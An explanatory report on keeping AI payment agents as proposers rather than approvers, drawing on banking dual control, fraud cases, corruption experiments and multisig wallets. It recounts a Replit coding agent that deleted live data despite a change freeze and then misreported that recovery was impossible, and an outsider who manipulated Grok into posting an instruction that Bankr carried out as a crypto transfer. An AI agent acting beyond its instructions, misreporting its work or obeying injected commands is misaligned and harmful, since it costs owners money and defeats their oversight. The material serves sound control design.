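# Separating proposal from authorization for AI agents that move money or assets

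## What it means to let an agent propose payments but not approve them

Separating proposal from authorization means that one party prepares a transfer and a different party must consent before any money moves. Companies and banks have long applied this control to their own staff and call it dual control. It now matters for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, because they have begun to make payments. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a possible shift from payments that a person explicitly orders to payments that an agent decides on for that person, though they judge adoption to be at an early stage. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), the main danger comes from an agent's authority more than from made-up figures,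 because a single agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments undoes controls that firms built up over decades.

The arrangement has three roles. The proposer drafts a transaction and submits it for approval. The transaction cannot take effect until the approver consents. The executor then carries it out, for instance by sending the order to a bank. People, companies and software can each hold any of these roles, and one party can hold two of them. An agent that proposes without approving can choose the payee, fill in the amount and argue for the payment, but it only produces a request, and the payment does not go ahead if nobody responds.

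The agent's credentials have to prevent it from approving payments, because an instruction alone can't. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction, which the model could ignore, and the agent's credential still let it change the live database.

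### One invoice, from draft to record

Suppose a company receives a $4,200 invoice from a printing firm. The company keeps its books with Microsoft's Payables Agent and pays through Mercury, which provides business accounts.

Microsoft's Payables Agent monitors a mailbox and extracts the text of PDF invoices attached to emails. It looks for the issuer among the company's suppliers by tax registration number and by similar names and addresses, and if those fail, it uses an AI search of past transactions. It then suggests an accounting code for each line and produces a draft invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice to the accounts without explicit human approval.

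If the printer is a new supplier, the agent can fill in a supplier record, but the software blocks that record until a person unblocks it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* explains that this is because companies usually call a new supplier's finance department to confirm the supplier and its bank account, and in many places an audit requires them to. Approving the payee is a separate decision from approving the bill, since a reviewer could check every line of the printer's invoice and still send $4,200 to a stranger's account.

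Next, a supervisor reviews the draft. The agent does not match invoices against purchase orders or detect anomalies, so the supervisor has to find out elsewhere whether anyone ordered the brochures and whether they arrived. It is unclear how much of this review Microsoft will keep. Its FAQ lists turning a draft into an invoice as a high-risk action that requires human approval, but its overview marks some steps in the process that Microsoft intends to make optional in time.

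Paying a recorded invoice is a separate step, and Mercury's *Send Money*, a guide for programmers, describes two ways to do it. Software can submit a request, which waits until someone approves it in Mercury's dashboard. The approver must be an authorized user other than the person who created the software's access token, the credential it uses to log in. A company cannot switch this rule off, even if it has only one user with permission to send money. Software can also send the payment immediately, which bypasses the company's approval rules. As a safeguard, Mercury accepts immediate payments only from listed network addresses. This checks where an order came from, but not whether the company owes the money.

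A general read-write token permits sending money, but Mercury also issues tokens limited to particular operations, so a company that wants its agent only to propose payments should limit the agent's token to approval requests. With a general token and a listed address, the same agent could pay the printer without anyone's consent. Whether the agent can only propose payments or has sole authority over the account may depend on which token someone chose at setup.

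After approval, Mercury turns the request into a transaction, which ends as sent, cancelled, failed, reversed or blocked. An agent can also execute the payment. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports that BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a pilot in October 2026 in which agents complete invoice payments through suppliers' websites after the buyer has approved them. Such an agent has to pay exactly what the approver accepted. According to the UT Austin slides, the executing program should recheck the facts the approver relied on just before it pays, and if any of them has changed, it should stop and prepare a new proposal.

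The system also needs a record of who did what. Mercury's approval request shows who reviewed it, and Microsoft gives its agent its own user identity so that the log separates the agent's actions from a person's. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this record because it can be wrong. After the Replit deletion, the agent told its user that recovery was impossible, but the recovery worked.

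### Two reasons for a second party

The principle behind separating proposal from approval predates the products that use it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs only one. The paper credits this to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973, and explains that different programs, organizations or individuals can take charge of the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. Its examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

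An agent can cause all three failures on that list. It can misread an amount (an accident), accept a forged invoice as real (a deception), or act against the company it works for (a breach of trust). The word "single" matters as much as the list, because two keyholders who believe the same forged invoice will both approve the payment.

Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for complete mediation, meaning the system checks authority for every access to every object. They wanted designers to be skeptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Mercury's immediate payments skip the company's approval check by design, so Mercury puts a different control in its place.

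David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, gave a different reason in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Computing societies and US government bodies held a workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson argued that military security is mostly about who may read information, whereas a business mostly needs its records to be right. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but not that they match what is actually in the warehouse.

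Clark and Wilson's indirect remedy was separation of duty, which splits an operation into parts and gives each part to a different person. In their example of a purchase, one person authorizes the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the arrival of the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment. Someone who controls all four steps can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrive. With four people, the records should match reality unless those people conspire. Clark and Wilson accepted that a conspiracy would defeat the scheme, and suggested picking the participants at random so that conspirators could succeed only by luck.

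The two reasons lead to different requirements for an approver. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) require only that a different party hold the second key. Clark and Wilson (1987) require the second person to know something that the first did not supply, such as whether the brochures are on the shelf. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of the invoice meets the first requirement but not the second.

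### Keys, signatures and transfers that nobody can undo

Agents also move cryptocurrency, where the approver's consent takes a mathematical form. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, with no bank in charge. Control of an asset on the ledger depends on a private key, which is a secret number. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares the key to a bearer asset, because whoever holds it has authority and there is no permission that an administrator could revoke.

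The holder uses the key to make a digital signature, a number computed from the key and a particular message. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key without learning the private one. Wallet software usually signs a hash of the transaction, a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes if any detail of the transaction changes. In symbols, for a transaction *m*, a hash function *H*, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*:

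h = H(m), σ = Sign(sk, h), and the network accepts the transfer only if Verify(pk, h, σ) is true.

A valid signature shows that someone used the key on this exact transaction, but not that they read it. Assets can also be held in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that moves them according to its own rules, which can require signatures from several keys.

Mistaken payments are harder to reverse on a blockchain than on a payment card. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the bank that issued the card can recover the money from the merchant under the card network's rules. On a public blockchain, Algithami notes, nobody can roll back a finalized transaction without breaking the assumptions that let the ledger's users agree on its contents. The recipient may choose to return the money, and some token issuers can freeze balances, but the payer has nowhere to file a dispute.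 Approval is therefore usually the last point at which anyone can stop a blockchain transfer.

Developers therefore try to keep private keys away from agents. The documentation of Base, a blockchain network, warns that a key in an agent's conversation can end up in logs, from which other systems could extract it. It recommends wallet services that hold the key themselves and accept requests from the agent. This separates proposer from approver only if something can refuse a request before the service signs the transaction.

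### Grok and Bankr, May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on instructions written in ordinary language, including posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. On May 4, 2026, an outsider got Grok to post a reply containing a transfer instruction. Bankr's software treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, then signed and broadcast a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens to the outsider's address.

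Estimates of the funds' value vary with the price used. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives both roughly $150,000 and, at the time of the transfer, about $174,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20% would be discussed with the token's community. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, called the episode theft and said the person who took the funds offered to return the 80% only after its members had obtained his personal details.

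The reply came from Grok's own account, and nobody had stolen a key, so a check on the sender's identity would have passed. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes authenticating a requester from authorizing access, but Bankr's software treated authentication as authorization. Grok in effect proposed the payment and Bankr executed it, with no approver between them, so a single deception was enough.

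CryptoSlate names three controls that would have changed the outcome at the point of execution: human confirmation, a list of permitted recipients and a spending limit. Human confirmation is the missing approval step. According to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so adding it would first have required someone to take on the job of approver.

*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes an earlier warning. In March 2025, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (another cryptocurrency) in trading fees, and Bankr then announced that it would stop responding to Grok. This was apparently the block that Bankr's founder said was lost in a full rewrite of the software. Bankr restored a stricter version after the May theft. By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* also listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, but the list of permitted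 recipients was still off by default. At $500 a day, moving $174,000 would have taken 348 days. Such a cap limits the loss, but a fraudulent transfer of $499 would still go through without anyone looking at it.

### What decides whether the separation holds

An approver on the organization chart may or may not constrain the agent. That depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the agent go round the approver? Mercury's immediate payments are one such way round, if the agent's token allows them. The payments company Fintoc has another: its connector for AI agents can ask the user to approve a group of operations, but in chat programs that cannot display the approval form, the agent carries out the changes with no approval.

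2. Does the approver see the true transaction? Microsoft's supervisor can compare the draft with the original PDF. Someone who signs a blockchain transfer approves a hash, which no person can read, and has to trust whatever a screen shows about it.

3. Does the approval expire? Fintoc's approvals lapse after 15 minutes. Without a time limit, an approval can outlive the facts that justified it, for example after the supplier has withdrawn the invoice.

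4. Does the approver really review? Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that creates "an opportunity for human judgment" before access. People can let the opportunity pass. Rubber-stamping is approval without a review that could have led to refusal, and in a payment log it looks the same as care.

5. Do approvers fail independently? A second approver adds little if both rely on the same screen, the same software or the same summary from the agent, because one fault or one lie can then defeat them together.

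## How companies and banks divide the making and approving of payments

Banks call the person who proposes a payment the maker and the person who approves it the checker. More than two people usually handle a large payment, because people at different points in the process can catch different mistakes and frauds.

### A $180,000 payment, step by step

Suppose a food manufacturer buys a $180,000 packing machine from a supplier it has never used. The payment would typically go through eight steps, though the details vary by firm.

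The purchasing department enters the supplier's name, tax number and bank account, and someone else approves this record before anyone can pay the supplier. This guards against invented suppliers. Later changes to the record need the same approval, because a forged email announcing a new bank account can divert an otherwise proper payment.

When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note. This check, called a three-way match, catches wrong prices and bills for goods that never came or that nobody ordered. It works only if the documents come from different people, which is why Clark and Wilson wanted to split a purchase among four employees.

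The clerk then enters the payee, account, amount and date. Software can catch some of the typing errors made at this step, for instance by refusing an invoice number the company has already paid. For large sums, some banks have a second person retype the amount without seeing the original entry, because people who only look over a number tend to see the one they expect.

Next, a second person approves the payment. This guards against a clerk who pays a friend, and it gives someone another chance to notice a typing error. The software has to enforce the rule by refusing any approval from the login that created the payment.

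Who must approve a payment depends on its size. The manufacturer might let a supervisor approve up to $10,000 and the finance director up to $100,000, and require two directors above that, so the packing machine would need two directors. These value tiers limit how much one careless or dishonest approver can lose. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises US banks, includes a cap on what one individual may transfer in its list of prudent controls for a bank's wire customers. An employee could avoid the two-director requirement by splitting the machine's price into two invoices of $90,000, each just under the $100,000 limit, so the software should add up recent payments to a supplier before it picks the tier.

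Before the money goes out, someone phones the supplier to confirm the account number. This call-back guards against forged bank details. The caller has to take the phone number from an independent source, such as the signed contract, because whoever forged an invoice will have put their own number on it. Banks also use call-backs to confirm that a customer really ordered a wire. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, written for examiners of US credit unions, call for written agreements that specify any call-back requirements. The FDIC has its examiners check that call-backs meet the conditions of the bank's insurance, since a bank that skips the call could be unable to claim for the lost money.

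A treasury employee then releases the payment to the bank. Separating release from approval gives the company a chance to notice if someone altered the payment after the directors saw it, or if the supplier has since cancelled the order.

Finally, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the company's ledger. Reconciliation can reveal a loss while the money is still recoverable, though it cannot prevent one. An embezzler who also does the reconciling can hide the theft. Delaware Banker's *Accounting for Success* (2025) therefore advises lenders to look for businesses where the person who approves a bill does not also write the check and reconcile the account. It credits this single control with preventing the most common types of embezzlement.

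US supervisors check banks for much the same division of labor. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for these supervisors, covers large transfers between banks in its *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004). Under the accompanying *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, examiners determine whether a bank has dual control over funds transfers and whether it keeps authorization lists from its customers. An FDIC module on wire transfers (2024) still refers examiners to the booklet.

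### Four failures

In February 2016, outsiders used credentials stolen from staff at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order 35 transfers worth about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders went through Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and passed its authentication. Bangladesh Bank had separate logins for creating and approving a payment message, but the outsiders could act as both maker and checker, so no genuine approver had to see the orders.

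The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders and paid five, worth about $101 million. An intermediary bank questioned a misspelled recipient name, which saved $20 million bound for Sri Lanka. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh recovered only a small part of it. The orders went out as the Bangladeshi weekend began. The printer that normally made a paper copy of each Swift message was not working, and the New York Fed's questions arrived when the office was closed. Bangladesh Bank had no check independent of those logins, such as a call-back to a named person or a fixed list of payees.

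Swift responded with a security program for its customers. The program's controls aim to secure the bank's systems, limit who has access, and detect and respond to anomalies. The access controls include managing identities and separating privileges. According to Deloitte, the 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, and every Swift user must attest each year to how it complies and support this with an independent assessment. Control 2.9 is the most relevant to the Bangladesh case. Its 2022 text, which the compliance service Securitm reproduces, calls for banks to keep outgoing payments "within the expected bounds of normal business". Sudden transfers of tens of millions of dollars from a central bank to private accounts fall outside those bounds, even if every login is valid.

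In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a single branch in Mumbai. According to its complaint to investigators, branch staff with Swift credentials had for years issued guarantees on behalf of a diamond jeweller's companies, and foreign branches of other Indian banks lent money based on those guarantees. The staff sent the guarantees over Swift but did not enter them in the bank's main ledger, so reconciling the ledger alone would not have revealed them. The two systems were not connected, so Swift accepted guarantees for which the ledger showed no credit limit, collateral or debt.

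Dual control failed here because the people supposed to check each other cooperated, and because the record everyone else relied on was incomplete. The scheme came to light in January 2018, after a key official retired and the jeweller's companies asked for new guarantees. A different official asked for cash as security, and the companies replied that they had never had to provide any. India's central bank then pressed banks to connect Swift to their ledgers.

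In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, with no theft or collusion involved. The bank administered Revlon's loan and, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), was supposed to process $7.8 million in interest payments to the lenders. It also repaid the loan itself, three years early and with its own money.

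According to the trial court's decision of February 2021, Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest in the way this deal required. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. This required filling in three fields, but the maker filled in only the one labelled "principal", and a checker and a senior approver both agreed that this was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but they all expected the interest to leave, and neither the warning nor anything else they saw plainly stated how much money was about to go out.

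Staff noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial judge ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running file on the case, records settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022, 28 months after the mistaken approval.

*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) draws on an internal account to describe a larger error in April 2024 at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company. Four payments totalling $280, bound for a customer's escrow account in Brazil, had become stuck in the bank's systems after a sanctions check. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which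 the employee failed to delete. A second official, assigned to check the entry before processing, also missed the error, and Citigroup credited the customer with $81 trillion.

Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. The third employee caught the error by seeing its effect on the balances, while the checker had reviewed the entry itself. A fixed ceiling in the backup screen would have blocked the entry even if no one had noticed the error. Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw.

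Citigroup could easily reverse the $81 trillion entry because it was between two of its own ledger accounts. Citibank had to go to court over the Revlon money because it had reached other companies. On a blockchain, an error found 90 minutes later might have been too late to reverse.

### When two officials share a bribe

The Mumbai case raises the possibility that a second person joins in a fraud instead of stopping it. Economists have studied this in the laboratory with bribery games. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran one at the University of Munich with 192 participants. One player, the briber, could send an official between 0 and 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do nothing in return, or accept it and return the favor. Returning the favor gained the briber 16 units, cost the official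 4 and cost the public 24. The "public" was other participants in most sessions and a donation to Doctors without Borders in the rest. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions contained no mention of corruption.

One official decided alone in half of the sessions, and two decided in the other half, where either could block the deal. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If the messages didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect.

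Officials deciding alone completed 25% of possible corrupt deals. Pairs in which either official could veto a deal completed 47% when each received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the two officials had decided independently, each agreeing as often as officials deciding alone, pairs would have completed only about 6% of deals (0.25²).

The officials' choices and messages show how the veto often failed to stop deals. When the two officials initially disagreed about returning the favor, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements, of which more than half argued for a strategy that would bring in more bribe money and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. The official who wanted the deal usually had the more persuasive argument, because the deal paid them both.

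A later study, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015), found a similar pattern when comparing individuals with groups in Germany and China. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether they were paying bribes or taking them, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) released, cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. In another experiment, however, applying the two-person rule to the briber's side made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

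Lambsdorff (2015) reviews this research in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* and suggests two reasons for the result. Colleagues who work as a pair develop solidarity and overlook each other's lapses. Each can also excuse a bad decision on the grounds that the other did not object. Lambsdorff still recommends a second signature for large bank transfers, where the aim is to stop one person's error.

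The experiments tested dual control under unfavorable conditions. Both officials profited from the bribe, they ran no risk of being caught, and they could talk before deciding. An approver in a company normally gains nothing from a bad invoice unless the proposer offers a share. The results are therefore most relevant to approvers who also benefit if a payment goes through, such as two managers whose bonuses depend on the same deal, and have little bearing on cases like the $81 trillion credit, where nobody stood to gain.

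### Second approvers in real banks

The best field evidence for a second approver comes from lending. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's consent. The bank paid loan officers by volume and risk managers a fixed salary, and it blamed the risk managers for excessive defaults.

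Because risk managers received the riskier loans, Berg compared applications just on either side of the bank's threshold, which should be nearly alike apart from the extra approval. For borrowers in two of the better rating classes, 5.26% of loans just below the threshold defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77% of those above it. When the bank moved the threshold in May 2009, defaults dropped only among the types of loan that newly needed approval. Berg estimates that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

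Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they received and never spoke to the applicants. One application they refused was for an old house that plainly needed refurbishment. The loan officer's figures left out that cost, and the buyers' income couldn't cover it. In slides from May 2014, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate in the Catholic process for making saints, who "doesn't know more" but has different incentives. Clark and Wilson, by contrast, hold that the second person should have separate knowledge. At the bank Berg studied, an approver with the same file and an opposite motive was enough to make a large difference.

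Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found much less benefit. They examined 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks had proposed for small businesses. Most of the ratings needed a credit officer's approval. The loan officers knew in advance which ones did, and they proposed higher ratings in those cases. Credit officers expected this and lowered the ratings, but only enough to undo part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of a rating that credit officers could least easily observe and correct. Overall, the extra approval did not make the ratings more informative.

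The difference may lie in what the approver could verify. A mortgage file contains an income statement and a property appraisal, whereas part of a small-business rating is the loan officer's own opinion of the firm's management. Invoices are more like mortgages in this respect, if the approver sees the purchase order and delivery note and not just a summary. But both studies concern loans, and a loan can be a bad idea even if every document is true. Neither study measures how often approvers stop a false invoice or a mistyped amount.

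### When the maker is an agent

An agent can prepare payments much faster than a clerk, which changes the approver's job even if the procedure stays the same. A supervisor who spends three minutes on each invoice can review 160 in an eight-hour day. If an agent submits 1,000 a day, the supervisor has about 29 seconds for each, and the company has to hire more approvers, let the queue grow or accept shallower reviews.

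Value tiers also work less well when the volume of payments is high. Under the food manufacturer's rules, 50 payments of $9,000 would move $450,000 without a director or the finance director seeing any of them. A clerk who entered that many in a morning would attract attention, but an agent might do so routinely. Tiers for agents therefore need limits on daily totals as well as on each payment.

Employees also behave carefully because they could lose their jobs. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) found evidence of such career concerns at a commercial bank that regularly moved loan officers between borrowers. Officers who expected a move reported bad news more accurately, because their careers would suffer more if a successor exposed it than if they reported it themselves. An agent has no career to protect, and although its developer can retrain it and its owner can switch it off, a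 company cannot assume that either prospect makes it careful with payments. The company therefore has to rely on limits and approvals to prevent the carelessness that fear of dismissal discourages in staff.

The Swiss loan officers inflated their ratings because their pay or evaluations depended on lending. A developer could create a similar pressure on agents by training or selecting them based on how many of their proposals are approved. An agent might then learn to write convincing justifications without getting better at choosing payments. An approver who works from the original documents is less likely to be misled than one who relies on the agent's explanation.

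Nearly the same failure as at Bangladesh Bank can happen with an AI agent. If the agent works on a computer where the approver is also logged in, or can read the approver's email and one-time codes, it can act as both maker and checker. The company needs to keep the approver's credentials out of the agent's reach, and it should not let the agent supply the phone number for a call-back.

Bribery is less of a risk with AI agents than with people, because an agent cannot spend a share of the proceeds and does not build up years of loyalty to a colleague. An outsider can still manipulate an agent with a misleading message, as the Grok transfer showed. Rotation is also less useful with agents. The new official in Mumbai exposed the guarantees by asking for security that the predecessor had not required, but a fresh copy of the same agent would probably make the same choices as the old one. Similarly,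 if a company uses two copies of one model as maker and checker, both may miss the same errors.

Companies can test agents more thoroughly than they can test staff. Before giving an agent access to real accounts, a company can run it through thousands of test invoices, including forgeries, duplicates and amounts with too many zeros, and repeat the whole test whenever the software changes.

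## How multisig wallets and threshold signatures enforce the separation

A company's dual control depends on software that its bank or accounting vendor runs, and it fails if one party obtains both logins, as at Bangladesh Bank. On a blockchain, the account itself can enforce the rule. A multisig is a wallet that moves assets only when *k* of its *n* keyholders have signed, so a 2-of-3 wallet needs signatures from two of its three keyholders. Each keyholder is a signer, an approver who consents with a cryptographic key.

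### A payment from a 2-of-3 wallet

Suppose a small company keeps its money in a multisig wallet made by Safe. The wallet is on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, and its three owners are an AI agent and two employees, Ana and Ben. The agent needs to pay a translator 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

The agent first fills in the transaction's main fields, which are the recipient, the amount and a data field that is empty for a simple payment but can hold instructions to another contract. The transaction also includes a nonce, a number that differs for each transaction so that nobody can use the same approval twice. Software computes a hash of these details, and the agent signs the hash. The agent then sends the proposal to Safe's Transaction Service, a server that holds pending transactions before they reach the blockchain.

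Ana opens Safe's app and finds the payment in a queue, where she can sign the same hash or leave it alone. Once two signatures exist, anyone can submit the transaction to the wallet's contract. According to Safe, the contract then takes five steps:

1. It computes the hash again from the submitted details.
2. It checks that each signer is a current owner.
3. It validates each signature.
4. It checks that the number of valid approvals meets the threshold.
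5. It executes the transaction, or undoes the whole attempt if any check failed.

Any change to the payment changes its hash, so raising the amount from 1 ETH to 10 ETH after Ana signs would invalidate her signature. The contract also requires the signatures to be in order of the owners' addresses. This makes duplicates easy to reject, so the agent cannot reach the threshold by signing twice. However, the contract cannot check whether the translator did the work.

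### How many people have to agree

This arrangement follows Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide for programmers whose sample code creates a 2-of-3 wallet with an agent as one owner. Three pairs of signers can approve a payment:

- the agent and Ana
- the agent and Ben
- Ana and Ben

When an agent holds one key to a 2-of-3 multisig wallet and signs every payment it proposes, only one person, not two, has to approve each payment. The agent's signature counts toward the two required, but it adds no review because the agent is only approving its own proposal.

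An outsider who deceives the agent needs only one of two employees to approve a malicious transaction. The guide's promise that nobody can compromise the account by convincing the agent to execute such a transaction therefore holds only for the agent acting alone. The guide also mentions that collecting approvals can delay a transaction by minutes or hours.

Safe also recommends 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 wallets. If a wallet requires *k* signatures and agents hold *a* of the keys, a payment needs at least *k* − *a* human signatures, or none if *a* is at least *k*.

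| Wallet | Keys held by agents | Human signatures needed if every agent signs | Human signatures needed if no agent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2-of-4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-of-3, agent only proposes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If one of the owners is an agent, a 3-of-5 wallet is the smallest set-up Safe recommends that requires at least two people to agree to every payment.

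The 2-of-4 wallet comes from Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup*, which gives keys to two agents and two people. Five of the six possible pairs include a person, but the two agents can reach the threshold together. In the sample code, the second agent picks up the first pending transaction and executes it, and a comment notes where the agent "could check this transaction". If a programmer copies the code without adding a check, the second agent will approve everything. Raising the threshold to three would require a human signature, but then the two people could not move the money without an agent. A 3-of-5 wallet with three people and two agents solves both problems.

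A higher threshold makes theft harder but lockouts more likely. In a *k*-of-*n* wallet, a thief needs *k* keys, and the owners are locked out if they lose *n* − *k* + 1. For a 2-of-3 wallet both numbers are two. For a 5-of-7 wallet a thief needs five keys, but losing three locks the owners out. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models this choice and notes that the Bitcoin companies Unchained, Casa and OnRamp all sell products based on 2-of-3. In the model, the best threshold rises when keys are harder to lose and, perhaps surprisingly, when they are harder to steal. An agent's key is probably the easiest in the wallet to steal, because the agent has to run on a connected computer. A thief who has it needs only one more key to empty a 2-of-3 wallet.

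### Agents that propose without a vote

An agent can propose transactions without being one of the wallet's owners. Safe's *Proposers* describes a role that can prepare transactions but cannot sign them. A proposer can execute a transaction only after enough owners have signed it. If Ana, Ben and a third employee own a 2-of-3 wallet and the agent is a proposer, two of them must sign each transaction the agent proposes before it can go through.

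Safe stores the list of proposers on its own systems rather than on the blockchain. The contract counts only owners' signatures, so an outsider who got onto the list could fill the queue with false payments but could not approve any of them.

Sui's *Sagat* documents a similar role in a multisig tool for the Sui blockchain. Its external proposers can create proposals but cannot approve or execute them, which is slightly stricter than Safe's version. But the documentation also says that only members can create proposals, so a team should test the feature before relying on it.

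Sagat also lets a team give its signers different voting weights. One of its examples is a threshold of 5 out of a total weight of 6, split between two addresses. Both must sign if each has a weight of 3, but if the split is 5 and 1, one address can approve everything alone, even though the wallet lists two signers. A company that gives its agent a vote has to check the weights as well as the number of keys.

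### One key in several pieces

A threshold signature is one signature that several parties produce jointly, each holding only a share of the key. Wallet companies often call the technique multi-party computation, or MPC. For example, a secret key of 7 can be split among three parties so that any two of them can use it. The split uses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three parties receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line, and so the key. The first two parties could compute it as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height.

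Real systems use very large numbers, and they replace the line with a curve when the threshold is above two. The parties also create their shares jointly, so nobody chooses the line or ever holds the whole key.

To sign a payment, the parties exchange encrypted intermediate values over several rounds, and these combine into a signature. They do not pool their shares, because whoever combined them would have the whole key. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) explains that the signature is mathematically identical to an ordinary one, and nothing on the blockchain distinguishes the two.

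Threshold signing is difficult with ECDSA, the signature method that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Its formula multiplies the private key by another secret number, and each party has only a piece of both. The parties must do this multiplication without showing each other their pieces, and each must prove to the others that it followed the rules. An implementation that leaves out part of such a proof can still produce valid signatures, so ordinary use will not reveal the mistake.

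### What an auditor can see, and whom the company must trust

A multisig transaction leaves evidence on the blockchain. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) notes that it reveals at least part of the access structure, meaning who is entitled to sign. An auditor looking at the translator's payment could see that the agent's and Ana's keys approved it and Ben's did not.

Threshold signatures differ in whether they reveal who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable signatures, which identify everyone who took part, from private ones, which reveal neither the signers nor the threshold. It describes a 2022 design by the cryptographers Boneh and Komlo in which only the holder of a special tracing key can identify the signers. The public cannot tell who produced a signature that looks like an ordinary one. If an agent helps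 produce such a signature, the company's own log may be the only evidence of which person approved the payment, or of whether anyone did.

A Safe wallet's threshold is stored on the blockchain, and changing it takes a publicly visible transaction that the current owners approve. With threshold signatures, the parties' own software enforces the threshold, and *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* points out that the parties can change who holds shares without any transaction. This is convenient when an employee leaves, but a customer watching the blockchain would not notice if a company went from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5. Threshold signatures cost less on Bitcoin because a multisig transaction grows with each required signature, while a threshold transaction stays the same size.

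Users of a multisig have to trust both the contract's code and the screen that shows them the transaction. Sui's documentation warns that Mysten Labs runs both Sagat's web interface and the server behind it. The documentation advises users to check each transaction in a second place, such as their own wallet, or to run the software themselves. If Safe's server shut down, the contract would still require the same number of signatures.

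Users of threshold signatures have to trust the signing software, and often a wallet provider that holds one of the shares. The provider may also run a policy engine, software outside the agent that allows or refuses transactions by fixed rules. No contract on the blockchain enforces the threshold if this software fails. In *ERC-8199*, a draft standard for agents' wallets, Kim (2026) similarly objects that policy engines run inside protected hardware are convenient but rely fully on central trust.

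### Ways round the threshold

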